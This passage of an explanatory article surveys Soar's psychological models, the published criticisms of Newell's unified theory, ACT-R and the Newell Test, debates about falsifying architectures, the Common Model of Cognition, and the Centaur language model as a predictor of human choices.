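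Lewis and colleagues report that SC-Soar solved ten of the 15 series that Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky had used in a 1963 study of human subjects. The five it failed to solve were among the hardest. For the other ten, the number of decision cycles SC-Soar took to find the pattern corresponded closely to how difficult people found the series. This is good qualitative evidence, because the model was performing the task and the difficulty showed up in how long it took. But ten problems are not many, and SC-Soar may have failed on the other five only because it lacked some piece of knowledge. It also learned as it worked, and nobody had yet compared that learning with people's.

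NL-Soar was designed to understand English at normal reading speed, 200 to 300 words per minute. It applies one comprehension operator to each word. At an impasse, it uses lower problem spaces to work out how the word fits the grammar and the situation, checking the possible constraints one at a time. Chunking then combines the checks into a production that performs them all at once, so NL-Soar can process the next similar sentence quickly.

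In 1990 NL-Soar's grammar covered about 75% of a textbook outline of English, and the system could interpret simple instructions. In a preliminary analysis of a very small set of sentences, about half the chunks applied only to particular words. The others mostly depended on a particular grammatical form and type of meaning. What NL-Soar learned from one sentence therefore helped with few others, and reading at full speed would take a very large number of chunks. The group accepted this requirement as part of the theory. It is plausible, since fluent readers have had years of practice, but the group had not shown that the method would work for a whole language. It also had not yet compared NL-Soar with the standard findings about how people read.

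### Laird's part

All the Soar models depended on Laird's work on the architecture, especially the impasses and subgoals, but he was less involved in the individual psychological models. *In Pursuit of Mind* has a table listing Newell's co-developers on each system he worked on. It lists Laird for Soar itself and its version of R1, the program that configured computers, and other people for the models of syllogisms, series completion and browsing. The table leaves out Laird's research with his own students at the University of Michigan.

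Some of that research was on robots. Robo-Soar used a camera and a mechanical arm to line up blocks, and had to push a button at once if a warning light flashed. Hero-Soar drove a mobile robot around a room in search of cups. In both, a single production could trigger a reflex, such as stopping the wheels when an object was in the way. Soar could also choose an action as an operator, or reach an impasse and plan.

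Lewis and colleagues, who included Laird, state that the robot systems were "not psychological models of perception and action". The robots had sonar and a gripper in place of human senses and hands, and the group still hoped to add psychologically realistic ones. The robots were relevant to a theory of the mind because people also must act in a changing, uncertain world and break off what they are doing when something urgent happens. Robo-Soar and Hero-Soar showed that the architecture could meet some of these demands, but did not show whether people meet them in the same way.

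Three other projects came closer to psychology. Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird (1993), in *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition*, place them among the answers to critics of Newell's book:

- Reviewers had complained about how Soar dealt with induction. Craig Miller and Laird responded with a model of how people learn concepts from examples. It looks for a stored rule that matches everything it has noticed about an object, and ignores one feature after another until some rule fits. It then stores a slightly more specific rule, so its judgements improve gradually even though each rule either matches or does not.
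- Critics also found the treatment of perception weak. Mark Wiesmeyer, in a doctoral thesis at Michigan, used operators to model how people shift their visual attention without moving their eyes.
- Scott Huffman and Laird worked on learning procedures from instructions in English, which bore on two complaints, about language and about integration. The learner carries out the instructions, works out why they succeed, and keeps the result in a more general form. This was mainly a demonstration of an ability, and it did not attempt to match measurements of human learners.

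The same overview lists no work addressing several other complaints, including those about uncertainty and about how people recognise items they have just seen.

Laird later returned to human data with a model that used Soar's newer memories. *Modeling the Remote Associates Test as Retrievals from Semantic Memory* (2022), by Jule Schatz, Steven Jones and Laird, describes a model of a test that gives people three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, here "cheese". Activation spreads from the three words to their associates in semantic memory, and Soar retrieves candidates until it finds one that fits.

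Schatz and colleagues tried several large databases of word associations and several versions of the retrieval process, and compared the results with how hard people find each problem. They concluded that difficulty depends mainly on whether the links to the answer exist, how strong they are compared with competing links, and whether a person can make several retrievals. This test was more systematic than most of those done on the 1990 models, because it compared rival versions on the same human data. The results are weaker support for Soar in particular, since the model took its idea of spreading activation from ACT-R. Much of the model's success also depends on the associations in the databases, which are knowledge rather than part of the architecture.

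### The group's verdict in 1990

Lewis and colleagues had already acknowledged this difficulty in 1990. The models all ran on the same architecture, but each needed its own knowledge, which was "often ad-hoc". That makes it hard to tell how much of a model's success is due to Soar. They said psychology as a whole had this problem, and *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* later discussed it. Lewis and colleagues thought that combining models, as in SC-Soar, which used the structure of NL-Soar, would partly help because shared parts leave the modeller with fewer choices.

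They thought Soar had become a genuine candidate for a unified theory and called its breadth impressive. But they judged the coverage "quite patchy" and said this substantially weakened Soar's claim to be a coherent theory. Research had often followed the needs of the program rather than the questions psychologists were asking, which left NL-Soar deficient by the standards of linguistics and psycholinguistics. The architecture was also changing, and the group had become convinced that Soar's existing production memory was computationally unrealistic. Overall, they considered Soar still "nascent" and concluded that "a substantial wait-and-see attitude is still justified".

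## Can one architecture explain cognition?

Outside critics were harder on Soar than the group itself had been. In 1992 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the views of 26 commentators on *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Newell finished his reply to them in the last months of his life, according to the journal's obituary, *Allen Newell (1927–1992)*. *Artificial Intelligence* followed with eight reviews in 1993. The main objections were that Soar could fit almost any behaviour, that it left out too much of the mind, and that it rested on the wrong kind of mechanism.

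### Too much freedom

Patrick Suppes, in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992), doubted that Newell had explained much by describing every task as a search through a problem space. He pointed out that physicists could restate all their problems in terms of particles but would make no progress until they added specific assumptions about how the particles behave. In the title of their commentary, Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce similarly called Soar "a world view, not a theory".

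Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice examined Newell's method at length in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They compared his project to the grand theories of the 1930s, when psychologists such as Clark Hull tried to derive behaviour in general from a few principles of learning. They thought Newell had not shown how to avoid the difficulties those theories had.

Cooper and Shallice also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A program needs many details settled before it will run, and the theory may not cover most of them. When Laird later limited Soar's decision procedure to selecting operators, for example, a psychologist could not easily tell whether the change was a new claim about people or a way to tidy the program. Cooper and Shallice called Soar an impressive body of research but "ill specified" as a psychological theory, and concluded that it did not stand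 up to close empirical scrutiny.

The Soar group had already replied that ad hoc knowledge is a problem for all of psychology. That is true, but it shows only that Soar is no worse than its rivals, and Newell had argued that a unified theory would do better. The group's hope that combining models would reduce modelers' freedom is sound in principle, but it depends on researchers building the combined models.

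### What the theory left out

Steven Vere, another of the 1992 commentators, warned that specialists would defend their own fields against any theory this broad, which he called the "attack of the killer bees". He suggested a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which a general theory would compete on its total score and would not have to beat the best specialist in each event.

Rosenbloom and colleagues drew 17 complaints from the commentaries and listed later work on them. Besides the gaps over uncertainty and recognition memory, they listed no work on consciousness or Soar's bias towards artificial intelligence. For emotion, they listed only a model of agents in organisations. The list was stronger on development, where it included Q-Soar, a model of how children learn that spreading out a row of objects does not change their number.

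Suppes thought the thin treatment of language was the book's central fault. He estimated that psychologists had published more than 10,000 articles with substantial data on language acquisition, and Newell had dealt with none of them. Newell had listed features of Soar that agree with human cognition, such as pursuing goals, responding to interruptions and learning without understanding how. Suppes noted that most of them apply equally to animals without language.

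In 1992, Newell turned the criticism about short-term memory back on psychologists, complaining that their theories set limits on it without showing that a person with those limits could function intelligently. This is a fair point, because a theory can fit experiments on remembering lists and still be wrong if it implies that nobody could follow a story. But Soar itself still sets no limit on the size of working memory, as Laird (2022) acknowledges in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. He writes that this makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to model how people manage short-term memory.

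Soar researchers have made more progress on emotion, which the architecture originally omitted and which they began to address only well after Newell's death. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2008) combined Soar with Klaus Scherer's appraisal theory, in which emotions arise from how a person evaluates events, for example as unexpected or as helpful to a goal.

### Symbols and a single mechanism

Donald Norman reviewed the group's account of Soar in 1991. He admired Soar's scope but thought its value as a theory of human cognition depended on Newell's hypothesis that intelligence requires a system for manipulating symbols. By then connectionists were building models from networks of simple units, which learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Norman wanted more evidence about human intelligence before choosing between the two approaches and challenged Soar's opponents to match what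 it had achieved.

Suppes was sceptical of purely connectionist theories too, but he thought connectionists were right to put probability at the centre. People face uncertainty when they perceive, plan, act and learn. He complained that there was "no such word as Bayes" in Newell's theory.

Part of the dispute was about what a symbol is. Newell meant whatever lets a mind bring knowledge from where it is stored to where it is needed, not a word or a mathematical sign. He argued that a finite region of a brain or computer can hold only so much knowledge, so a mind that knows a great deal must store its knowledge in many places and retrieve it from them. Under that definition, a brain made of neurons could need symbols.

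In *On Unified Theories of Cognition* (1993), Rosenbloom and Laird answered that year's reviews. In their overview with Lehman, also from 1993, they describe Soar at four levels: its goals and knowledge, its problem spaces, its architecture, and the technology that runs it. The choice between an ordinary program and a neural network belongs to the fourth level, and Neuro-Soar was an attempt to build the architecture from a neural network. Laird still takes a similar position in his introduction to the current Soar, where he proposes that the regularities above the neural level are enough to capture how the mind functions, regardless of the underlying implementation.

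This reply works if the brain implements the symbolic description closely. Many connectionists thought the description was only an approximation that would fail wherever behaviour is a matter of degree. Their best-known example was the English past tense. Children often say "went", later say "goed", and eventually return to "went". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a network could produce errors like "goed" without a rule for adding *-ed*.

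Niels Taatgen later modelled the same pattern in ACT-R, the architecture of John Anderson and his colleagues. His model begins by retrieving past tenses from memory or copying them from similar verbs. It turns the copying into a general rule, which for a time overrides the weakly remembered exceptions. The exceptions return as repeated use strengthens them. The model needed both a symbolic rule and numbers to measure how useful the rule was and how strong each memory was. This suggests that the mistake was relying on symbols without such numbers, rather than using symbols at all. Soar has since added numeric preferences and memory activation. It has also given up learning by a single mechanism, so its critics were largely right on that question.

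### The Newell Test

In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere proposed the Newell Test, a way to judge architectures on breadth. Newell had twice listed the functions that a human architecture must perform, and they distilled his lists into 12 criteria with a suggested measure for each. They applied the test to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, the family of neural networks that grew out of work in the 1980s.

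ACT-R keeps facts in a declarative memory and skills in productions. Its productions respond to a small set of buffers, each holding one item, such as the current goal or a fact just retrieved. Only one production fires at a time. Every fact has an activation, which depends on how recently and how often the person has used it, and which determines how long retrieval takes. For a fact used only once, and leaving aside context and random variation, the standard equations reduce to

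retrieval time = *F*√*t*

where *t* is the time since the person used the fact and *F* is a constant. It takes five times as long to retrieve a fact after 100 seconds as after 4 seconds.

| Criterion | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Better | Mixed |
| Real-time performance | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
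| Coping with a changing world | Better | Mixed |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realisation in the brain | Worse | Best |

Each grade ranks a theory's performance on one criterion against its own performance on the others, so the table cannot show which theory is better overall. Anderson and Lebiere first gave ACT-R letter grades. After agreeing during peer review to add a second theory, they felt they could not fairly grade their own work against a competitor's.

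ACT-R earned its top grade because every step in a model has a duration, so every ACT-R model makes predictions about time. Anderson and Lebiere report that undergraduates in their classes were predicting absolute times without fitting any constants. Language was a weakness because Anderson and Lebiere did not know whether ACT-R could process it as fast as people do. They did not grade Soar but credited it with simulating pilots in an Air Force exercise involving 5,000 agents.

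In *Optimism for the future of unified theories* (2004), Anderson and Lebiere agreed with many of their commentators that classical connectionism was too restrictive and that other kinds of network could handle the symbolic side of thought. The test showed where each theory needed work, but it was much less useful for settling disputes because several of its measures, particularly those for evolution and development, depended on judgement.

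### Can an architecture be wrong?

Critics also complained that no single result could refute an architecture, because a modeller can always blame the knowledge in the model. Newell replied by citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists develop research programmes over time and do not abandon them after one failed prediction. Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, accepts that architectures can develop scientifically in this way but finds that Newell's own work on Soar followed Lakatos only loosely.

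Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core of assumptions that its supporters will not give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they may revise. Schultheis, in *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* (2009), explains that a revision counts as progress only if the programme can then account for more than before. Soar had a single long-term memory in 1990 and has since gained others, which Laird built mainly for artificial agents. If the single memory belonged to the core, the 1990 theory has failed and Soar is now the name of a different theory. If it belonged to the belt, the programme has survived, but its supporters need to show that the added memories explain more human data.

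Schultheis found a similar problem in ACT-R. Its basic division between facts and skills had lasted since 1976, but 17 of the 35 modelling papers he reviewed from 2007 and 2008 had considerably changed the belt of secondary assumptions around it. Researchers seldom rebuilt old models in new versions, so nobody knew whether any one version could reproduce all the successes credited to ACT-R.

Schultheis also asked what ACT-R rules out. If people respond more slowly in condition A than in condition B, an architecture that can just as easily produce the opposite result does not explain the difference. Schultheis proved that ACT-R can compute anything a computer can, by building two quite different universal computing machines in it. Newell thought human flexibility required this power, so he would not have objected to that. Schultheis objected that ACT-R can carry out the same computation in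 many ways that take different amounts of time, while people presumably have far fewer.

The proof does not show that ACT-R can produce every behaviour. Because its steps take fixed times, a model cannot respond to a signal by pressing a button in under 100 milliseconds, or do mental addition and multiplication together as fast as either alone. A modeller can make behaviour slower or more roundabout, but has much less freedom to make it faster.

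### The Common Model of Cognition

In his comparison of ACT-R and Soar, Laird attributes many of their differences to their purposes. Researchers have developed ACT-R mainly to model people, and Soar mainly to build general agents. ACT-R's few buffers force a model to keep storing and retrieving intermediate results, which makes it more like a person with a limited short-term memory. Soar's substates make it easier for an agent to plan, reason about its own reasoning and take another agent's perspective.

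Laird also found many similarities between Soar and ACT-R. In both, productions respond to working memory, a separate memory holds facts, and numbers that the agent cannot inspect influence retrieval and choice. Soar's unit of deliberate action is an operator, which may involve several productions, while ACT-R's is a single production. In models of people, either takes about 50 milliseconds, half the nominal length of Soar's 1990 decision cycle.

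In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom described this shared core, which they later called the Common Model of Cognition. Its hub is working memory, which connects perception, movement, a procedural memory for skills and a declarative memory for facts. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as an evolving consensus with 16 assumptions about how the parts work. The model includes only features the community agrees are necessary, so it is deliberately incomplete and does not have to run as a program. This avoids specifying irrelevant details, but it also means the model alone cannot predict how long someone will take to do a particular task.

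Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested it another way in a 2021 *NeuroImage* paper, using brain scans of 200 people performing seven tasks from different areas of cognition. They matched each component of the Common Model to a brain region and translated the links between components into predictions about which regions influence which. They compared this network with six alternatives from neuroscience, three of them hierarchies and three with a central hub connected to every other region.

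The Common Model fitted best in each of the seven tasks and across all of them. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021), which sets out to build the model's modules from neural networks, cites the result as consistent with the modules and their interactions. The finding supports the Common Model's layout over six others. It does not show that the regions process symbols or productions, and it cannot favour Soar over ACT-R, because the test concerned what the two architectures share.

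Two proposals would extend the model to cover some of what was omitted in 1992. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) would add two linked modules, one for emotion and one for metacognitive assessment, with connections throughout the existing model. Laird and others (2025) separately proposed supporting metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, by representing the agent's abilities and mental processes in working memory. The existing mechanisms could then reason about them, with few changes to the model. Both are design proposals, and neither has yet been tested as an account of human data.

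### Centaur: unification by prediction

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took a very different approach in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters already trained on a vast amount of text. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written in plain English, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, takes the description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

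Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted their choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they compared. The measure was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur also handled changes to the story or structure of a task, and logical reasoning problems of a kind missing from its training. The comparison did not include Soar or ACT-R.

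No production-system architecture has predicted choices across as many experiments as Centaur. Binz and colleagues call a model with this range a first step towards a unified theory. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics replied that Centaur is not a theory of the mind at all. When they gave it a test of short-term memory, it recalled as many as 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. They also got it to produce reaction times of one millisecond. A theory of the human mind has to explain the mind's limits. ACT-R rules out both results because its steps take time and its memories decay, whereas Centaur had only learned how people tend to choose in experiments like those in its training data.

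*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that Centaur leads away from unified theories and towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. Newell wanted one set of mechanisms whose operation explains behaviour. Centaur's fixed structure is that of a general-purpose language model, and its choices resemble a person's almost entirely because of its training data.

Binz and colleagues had shown how such a model might help to build a theory. They took an experiment in which people choose between two products on the basis of expert ratings, and had another language model suggest a strategy that people might be using. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this strategy did not. Based on these choices, they replaced the strategy's either-or rule with a weighted mixture of two rules, and the new model fitted about as well as Centaur. The explanation came from this small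 model, which people can read and test. Centaur served as a benchmark for how much was left to explain.
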